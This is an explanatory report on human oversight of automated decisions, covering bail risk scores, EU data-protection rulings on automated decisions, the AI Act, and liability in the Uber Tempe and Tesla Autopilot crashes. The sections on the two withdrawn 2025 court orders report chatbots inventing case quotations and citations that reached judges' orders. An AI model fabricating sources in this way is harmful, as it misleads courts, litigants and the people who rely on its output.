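In Dane County, the formula on its own did worse than the judge, but in the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse than the formula. This is partly because the studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate constant and compare how well the judge and the formula rank defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the formula's actual recommendations, which depend on its threshold, and in Dane County the formula recommended bail far more often than the judge imposed it. A formula could rank people well and still do worse than the judge on this test if its threshold were too strict. The mid-Atlantic results suggest limiting some judges' overrides, and the Dane County results suggest checking the threshold before blaming the judge.

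Other research finds inconsistency among judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. It also reports that a model trained only to imitate judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning without the day-to-day variation. However, such a model also repeats any mistakes the judges share.

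A recommendation may change decisions even if it contains no new information. The economist Alex Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it.

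Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants who came before them in the run-up to the vote were more likely to stay in jail, but defendants' misconduct rates barely changed. The judges appear to have been protecting themselves from criticism. Automation bias, in which people trust a machine too much, would not explain the timing.

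### What older tools cannot show about current AI

Risk scores are short formulas that developers fitted to past cases. They use a handful of facts to predict a few outcomes that researchers can later check. Studies of these scores show how judges respond to a number and a recommendation, but the findings may not apply to a system that writes an argument from a whole case file. Judges may find a fluent explanation more persuasive than a bar chart, or they may spot a weak argument more easily than a bad score.

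The Dane County study also tested a language model, Llama 3, an open model released in 2024. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave it the same facts the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail as a Dane County judge would. It imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge and made more mistakes overall. The result shows that giving a general-purpose model the PSA's inputs is not enough to match a judge, but it is weak evidence about newer models or about how Llama 3 would have done with a transcript of the hearing.

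Drafting a judgment also differs from predicting misconduct. In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) point out that a judge has to decide which account of the facts to believe, apply the law and explain the result. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, that explanation can bind later courts. They argued against automating judges partly because the models of 2023 were nowhere near able to do this work, and that part of the argument is now dated. They also worry that automation could concentrate power, make the legal system more brittle and weaken policymakers' accountability, and these concerns do not depend on how capable the models are. When a court publishes an opinion with invented quotations, other people may rely on it before anyone notices.

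### Two orders withdrawn in July 2025

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, allowed shareholders to continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, a lawyer for the company wrote to him that his opinion misstated the outcomes of several cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Lawyers in another shareholder case had already cited the opinion to support their own arguments. Neals withdrew it the day after the letter, explaining only that the court had entered it in error.

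On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Lawyers for the state found that his order named parties who were not in the case, quoted words that were not in the law and relied on statements that nobody had filed. Wingate replaced the order. When the state asked him to explain the errors more fully, he called them clerical and declined to say more.

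The parties had no practical way to make either judge explain what had happened. Both judges did so in October, after Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask whether they or their staff had used AI. Neals replied that a law-student intern had used ChatGPT for research, without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told his staff about the ban only in person. He has since put it in writing. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from documents on the public docket.

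In both chambers, staff normally review a draft before the court issues it, looking up each cited case to confirm that it exists, contains the quotation and supports the point. Both judges said the documents went out before this review had taken place. Neither explained why he had not noticed the problem himself, though Wingate described the episode as a lapse in human oversight.

Neals mainly blames an intern who broke a rule against using AI, but the intern could not issue a court opinion. A ban also does nothing to detect AI text from someone who ignores it, whereas a citation check would have caught the invented quotations whatever their source. Wingate's remedy addresses the problem more directly. A second law clerk now reviews every draft before it reaches him, and staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

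AI still matters because it makes skipping citation checks much riskier. Chambers must have skipped them before, but a tired clerk working from real cases might have got a page number wrong or misread a ruling, whereas a chatbot can attribute a precise quotation to a judgment that contains nothing like it. A polished draft can also give the impression that somebody has already checked the citations.

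### The rules since then

On 31 July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI. It allows federal judges and their staff to use the technology but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. Users are supposed to check an AI tool's output and remain accountable for it. The guidance leaves individual courts to write their own policies, so two federal judges in the same state may have different rules.

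California required any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025 covering confidentiality, bias and the accuracy of the output. New York's court system introduced a policy in October 2025 that limits judges and staff to approved AI tools and requires training. In England and Wales, guidance updated the same month makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name, though they generally don't have to disclose the research or preparation behind a judgment.

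These rules require checking but mostly do not require evidence that it was done. Disclosing that a clerk used AI would not provide that evidence. Like the COMPAS warning, it would give the losing party a reason to be suspicious without identifying which sentence to doubt. A record of who looked up each citation would be more useful, and a chambers that already checks citations could keep one with little extra work.

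Invented citations appear far more often in lawyers' filings than in judges' orders. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of these cases. By the end of 2025 it held well over 500 from around the world, many involving people without a lawyer. Earlier that year, Charlotin estimated that new cases had increased from about two a week before the spring to two or three a day.

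He counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that somebody had relied on content an AI had made up. The total leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision. It also rises when courts become more alert, so its growth does not measure how much more often people are making the mistake. It cannot give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and check properly. Judges' own errors are especially likely to be missing, because the database includes only problems that a court has written about. Neals's short withdrawal notice, for example, did not mention AI.

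### What a signature certifies

A judge's signature turns a draft into an order that people must obey. It also identifies the judge as the person who made the decision, however many clerks or programs contributed to the text, so the losing party knows which ruling to appeal. Because Neals signed the CorMedix opinion, the decision was his rather than the intern's, ChatGPT's or its developer's, and he had the power to withdraw the opinion.

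A judge who signs an order is formally responsible for it, whether or not they have read the draft carefully. An order with an invented quotation looks the same on the docket as one whose citations three people have checked, and it takes effect just as quickly. The same is true of the parking clerk's confirmations, but a federal judge can refuse to sign and can usually make time to read.

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports their arguments. A judge can fine a lawyer who breaks this rule. In 2023, a New York judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. No equivalent rule applies to a judge who signs an order. The parties cannot sue a judge for damages over a careless ruling, and although an appeal can correct the result,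 it takes time and money.

Lawyers for the losing side did the check that was missing from both withdrawn orders. They had a reason to read every line and the means to look up the cases. A defendant without a lawyer might have accepted the citations as real. Opposing lawyers are also better at finding an invented quotation, which anyone can disprove by opening the case, than a subtler fault, such as a summary of the evidence that leaves out their best witness. With Wingate's printed cases, his chambers should catch invented quotations before an order goes out, but somebody there would still have to compare the draft with the record to find the subtler faults.

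## When European law counts a human as having decided

A federal judge who signs an order has decided the matter in law even if she never read the draft, but under European data-protection law a person's signature or click may not be enough to count as a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company or agency may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

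This protection covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If clicking "confirm" were enough to make a parking fine a human decision, the invented town could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click the button for each fine. Courts have therefore had to decide when a person's involvement is substantial enough for the decision to count as human.

### A credit score as a decision

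A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay by comparing her with others who share certain characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors it used and their weights, claiming trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

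The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order anything more. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

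Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low.

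The judges also worried about counting only the bank's refusal as the decision. Suppose Vera asks her bank why it turned her down. The bank has her score but not the reasons for it. She then asks the agency, which has the reasons but owes her no explanation, because legally it has made no decision. The judges called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would use it to get round Article 22. Treating the score as the decision gives the agency the duty to explain it.

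It also makes scoring of this kind unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied one, because the relevant statute regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

The judgment's weak point is that it relies on what banks do. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was less clear that a score counts as a decision than that the other conditions were met, and the CJEU used the Wiesbaden court's description to resolve the question. Whether an agency has made a decision therefore depends on how its customers use its scores. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with scores below its cut-off, and its loan officers refuse 196 of those 200. Vera is among the 200, so her score almost entirely determined the outcome. A second bank buys the same scores but lends to a third of the people below the cut-off. The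 judgment gives no percentage above which a bank counts as relying "strongly" on a score, and the agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

The CJEU's reasoning also applies beyond credit. The Dutch benefits office stopped payments to the parents with the highest risk scores before any civil servant had opened their files. Under that reasoning, stopping the payments would probably count as an automated decision in its own right, whatever the civil servant concluded later.

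### What the company has to explain

In a second credit case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing further.

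CK went back to court, where an expert said the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them came about. It tied this to the right to contest the decision, since people cannot argue against reasons they do not understand. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy the duty to explain, because neither is concise and intelligible. A national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal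 data had been different.

Such an answer might tell CK that she would have passed with the same income and a different address. She can dispute that, so it is more useful to her than a page of coefficients. It is less useful to an auditor, who needs the formula to check whether the agency applied one rule to everybody. The expert's list of other scores was meant for that check.

Companies can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company with trade secrets to protect shows the material to the regulator or court in closed proceedings. The regulator or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This procedure was not available to Eric Loomis in Wisconsin.

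### Uber's two reviewers

In both credit cases, one company produced the score and another issued the refusal. In Amsterdam, the software and the human reviewers were both Uber's. Four drivers sued the company after it permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Their suit was part of a group of cases against Uber and its rival Ola that the App Drivers & Couriers Union supported.

Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules. The company said that its operational risk team then investigated each signal under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The district court accepted Uber's description of the process. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that the court found "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the claim.

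The court of appeal reversed that ruling for three of the drivers in April 2023. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Turner (2023) quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

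The two courts disagreed about the same procedure. The district court relied on Uber's description of how its risk team worked, whereas the appeal judges wanted to know what the team's employees had done in these cases. The appeal judges' approach sensibly puts the burden of proof on Uber, because a driver cannot know what happened inside the team, while Uber can keep a record of it.

The EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 provide most of the remaining conditions for a working test. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam judgments, explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. BDK Advokati adds that the review must draw on all the relevant data. Together with the appeal judgment, these sources give four conditions: authority, competence, information and actual consideration of the case.

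The parking clerk fails on almost all of them. She cannot cancel a fine, never learns about the florist's boxes and has no time to consider each case, so her click does not make the fine a human decision. The Australian aged-care assessor is a closer case. She may be well qualified and may have spent a long time with the applicant, but she cannot change the funding level, so European law would probably treat that level as automated too.

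Counting a human as having decided can leave the affected person worse off. The appeal court held that the right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. The interview that took the fourth driver outside Article 22 therefore also weakened his claim to know how the software had assessed him, though he may have needed that information as much as the others did. Metikoš prefers the position of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The Amsterdam reading gives companies a reason to add a human, because doing so reduces what they have to disclose. The SCHUFA judgment, eight months later, limits this incentive where the software's output nearly determines the decision, but not where a person gives that output moderate weight.

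Enforcement has been slow. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling that October, in which a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to comply. A separate complaint, brought by a French human rights group in 2020 for more than 170 drivers, took six years to lead to a fine of €824.99 million, which the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

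Uber told Reuters that it would appeal against a "disproportionate fine" and that its policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*). The disputed events date from 2018 to 2022, so they do not show how Uber treats drivers now. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to implement a directive on platform work that requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

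In a newer collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses who gets the offer. Having a person review each decision would not help, because the passenger would leave before the review was finished. If the foundation wins, Uber would have to change what the software does or show that one of the exceptions applies.

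### What the AI Act requires before anyone decides

Under Article 22, a court usually examines the human step after the damage has occurred. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations to plan that step in advance for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses credit, ranks job applicants or determines eligibility for public benefits. It divides the work between the provider, roughly the developer that puts the system on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Articles 14 and 26 cover much the same ground as the four conditions:

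| | Provider must build in (Article 14) | Deployer must arrange (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A way to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system | Overseers who have the authority to do so |
| Competence | What overseers need to understand the system's abilities and limits | Training and support |
| Information | Means of interpreting the output correctly | Relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it |
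| Actual consideration | A design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias | Monitoring of the system in use |

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, it can be enough for someone to supervise the system and be able to step in, without approving each result. The exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for police and border work. A bank could therefore satisfy the AI Act with one well-trained supervisor and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

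Article 86 partly helps people like the fourth Uber driver. If a decision seriously affects someone, they can ask the deployer to explain what part a high-risk system played in it, even if a human made the final choice. When Metikoš wrote in 2023, the draft Act contained no such right. Separate EU rules on product liability cover compensation for defective systems.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as credit, hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

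The last row of the table is the weakest part of the scheme. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, 2025) examines what it means to write a psychological tendency, automation bias, into a statute. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention it, although the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles and whether her manager complains when she disagrees with the software. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and they question whether lawmakers should have regulated the risk itself instead of awareness of it. They want the Act's accompanying technical standards to draw on current research and to hold deployers to account as well.

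Awareness is also hard to enforce. If a loan officer accepts a bad score, she may have trusted it blindly or considered it and made a reasonable mistake. The 196 refusals at Vera's bank do not settle this, since officers who think carefully will mostly agree with a good score. A bank could test its officers by giving them a few files with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they catch. The Act does not expressly require such a test, but the results would be better evidence than a certificate from a training course.

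### Britain's definition and the EU's proposed change

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording makes explicit what the Amsterdam judges had to infer from the word "solely". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

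However, whether a human decided now matters less in British law. An organisation may generally make significant decisions by computer alone, with tighter limits only where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, have a human intervene and contest it. Human involvement therefore mostly comes after the decision, and only for those who ask. The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. That could give businesses certainty, but it could equally allow token checks to count as meaningful.

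The European Commission proposed a smaller relaxation of the EU's own Article 22 in November 2025, in a package separate from the AI Act amendment. The new text would list the circumstances in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, Vera could argue that her bank doesn't need to let software decide because it employs loan officers. Under the proposal she could no longer argue this, though she could still demand a human review afterwards.

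### Whether a genuine reviewer makes decisions better

A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still fail to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas the courts ask only whether a person could and did consider the case.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops.

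The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In the interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they lacked guidance on when to override a recommendation. So the choice of system affected the outcome more than the presence of a qualified person who was free to reject its advice. An experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a real hiring decision or the possibility of a lawsuit. The results also cover only discrimination, though many people expect a human overseer to catch that kind of error.

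Ben Green had drawn a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that, on the available evidence, people cannot perform the functions the policies assign them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because promising that a human will have the last word makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial system and later blame the human. *Loomis* fits this account, since the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a secret formula if they gave independent reasons.

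Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. Its case would then go to public, democratic review. The Joint Research Centre's results support requiring this evidence, because nobody could have predicted from the professionals' job titles that they would follow both systems equally.

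His argument is less convincing when applied to human involvement in general. Before Robodebt, compliance officers protected people like Dana quite well because they gathered facts that the computer did not have. An overseer who looks at the same file as the software, along with the software's answer, can contribute much less. Agencies and companies should therefore take the information condition most seriously of the four, and an interview is often the simplest way to meet it.

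Defenders of human review reply that it is meant to protect people's dignity and their ability to contest a decision, as well as to improve accuracy. Someone about to lose her income should be able to put her case to a person who can respond to it, even if that person predicts fraud no better than a program. The GDPR supports this view, since it guarantees a chance to be heard and to object, but not a more accurate reviewer. This argument supports giving the driver a hearing, but it does not justify having two employees confirm the decision without speaking to or meeting the driver.

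The hiring experiment also shows that a hearing helps only people who have reason to ask for one. A driver notices when Uber closes his account and can demand to speak to somebody. A woman whom a biased ranking puts eleventh for ten interview places sees only a rejection, and has no reason to suspect that a man with the same record came ninth. She won't ask for a review, so somebody has to test the ranking for bias before the employer uses it.

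## Drivers, car makers and liability for automated driving

While a loan officer can take several minutes over a decision, a person supervising a self-driving car may have three seconds to react, and somebody can die if she reacts too late. Courts then have to decide how to divide the blame between her and the company that built the car or employed her.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

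The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its records show this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Its response |
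|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | None; no conflict predicted |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, outside the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

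The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each time it reclassified Herzberg it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. The developers had also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them, using motorised dummies for practice.

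Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited a second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It did not alert the driver during that second, in which the car covered about 19 metres. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

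The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, a British research centre restaged the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed greatly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together.

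### What the driver and the company were doing

Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and for five of the last six seconds. A television programme was streaming on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers said it was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

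On any of these accounts, Vasquez was not watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Unlike the sub-postmasters who were held responsible for Horizon's errors, Vasquez had the means to prevent the harm.

Uber had made it more likely that Vasquez would fail. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for logging and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed every driver, but managers seldom checked the video unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 their checks caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, so managers should have known that the rule was not working. Investigators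 found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's video, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did (she had taken methamphetamine), and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

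### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants, pointed out that the operator must then watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Research on vigilance had found that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens.

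Automation also makes the second task harder. Manual skill fades without practice, and an operator who has not been controlling the process needs time to work out its current state. Yet the situations she has to take over are likely to be unusual, because the designers have automated the ordinary ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

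Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge's argument does not wholly excuse Vasquez, because she started streaming her programme before the car reached a public road, so boredom on the drive cannot explain that decision. The argument is a stronger criticism of Uber. A company that employs hundreds of people to watch a mostly reliable machine should expect some of them to stop watching, and Uber could have used its cameras to identify them.

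### The plea, and no charge for Uber

The local prosecutors, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision on charges to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter, which she wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings. She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen.

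Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyer blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee, while the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019).

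*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. It is not, but the NTSB's figure of two to four seconds suggests that Vasquez did not need to respond instantly. She was therefore only partly in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. She had real control and misused it, but the criminal case left out everything Uber had done to make her the car's last safeguard.

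### Benavides v. Tesla

Uber had trained Vasquez and told her what her job was, whereas George McGee was an ordinary Tesla owner. On 25 April 2019 he was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and adjusts speed but needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

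In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums Tesla has to pay, and dividing the compensation by 0.33 gives the approximate value of each loss:

```
                           whole loss    Tesla's 33%
                          ($ million)    ($ million)
Benavides's estate                 59           19.5
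Angulo                             70           23.1
compensation                      129           42.6
punitive damages                               200.0
Tesla owes                                     242.6
```

The other 67 per cent of the compensation, about $86 million, was McGee's share. Under Florida law each party generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so the victims cannot collect his part from Tesla. McGee had settled with them separately. The jury's split did not reduce the punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than cover a loss.

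Tesla's defence was that McGee caused the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support this defence in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and they argue that no car sold in 2019 would have saved him from such recklessness. The victims' side said the car should also have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not customary in 2019 and that the extra braking might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there, a trade-off Uber's engineers also faced.

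Florida courts judge a design either by what ordinary consumers expect or by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. The Chamber's point about custom is stronger on the first test than on the second. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. That year, after a fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB urged six manufacturers, including Tesla, to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. The alternatives were therefore feasible, and Tesla knew of the danger. It is less certain that they would have saved Benavides, because people also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation.

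The victims' other argument was about Tesla's marketing. Their lead lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). The Chamber answers that drivers knew they had to supervise the car. A driver can know this and still overestimate how much the car will handle, particularly if the company's chief executive has praised its abilities. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla complained after the trial that jurors had heard too much about Elon Musk's public claims.

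Tesla had successfully blamed a driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. The victims in Key Largo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. Nothing they had done gave the jury a reason to deny them compensation, so jurors only had to divide responsibility between McGee and Tesla.

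Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement, appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The cut would lower Tesla's total to about $170 million. The Chamber calls the existing ratio five to one, but it counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The punitive award is about one and a half times the victims' whole loss.

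In September the victims' side told the appeal court that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the judges to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### Britain's user-in-charge

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, sets out in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must be designed to hold these cars to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for keeping the car up to that standard.

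Suppose Maya switches on an authorised self-driving feature on a motorway and reads a novel in the driving seat. She becomes the "user-in-charge" and is immune from offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding, running a red light or dangerous driving. She must still be fit and licensed to drive, and she remains responsible for insurance, roadworthiness, parking and making sure that children wear seat belts.

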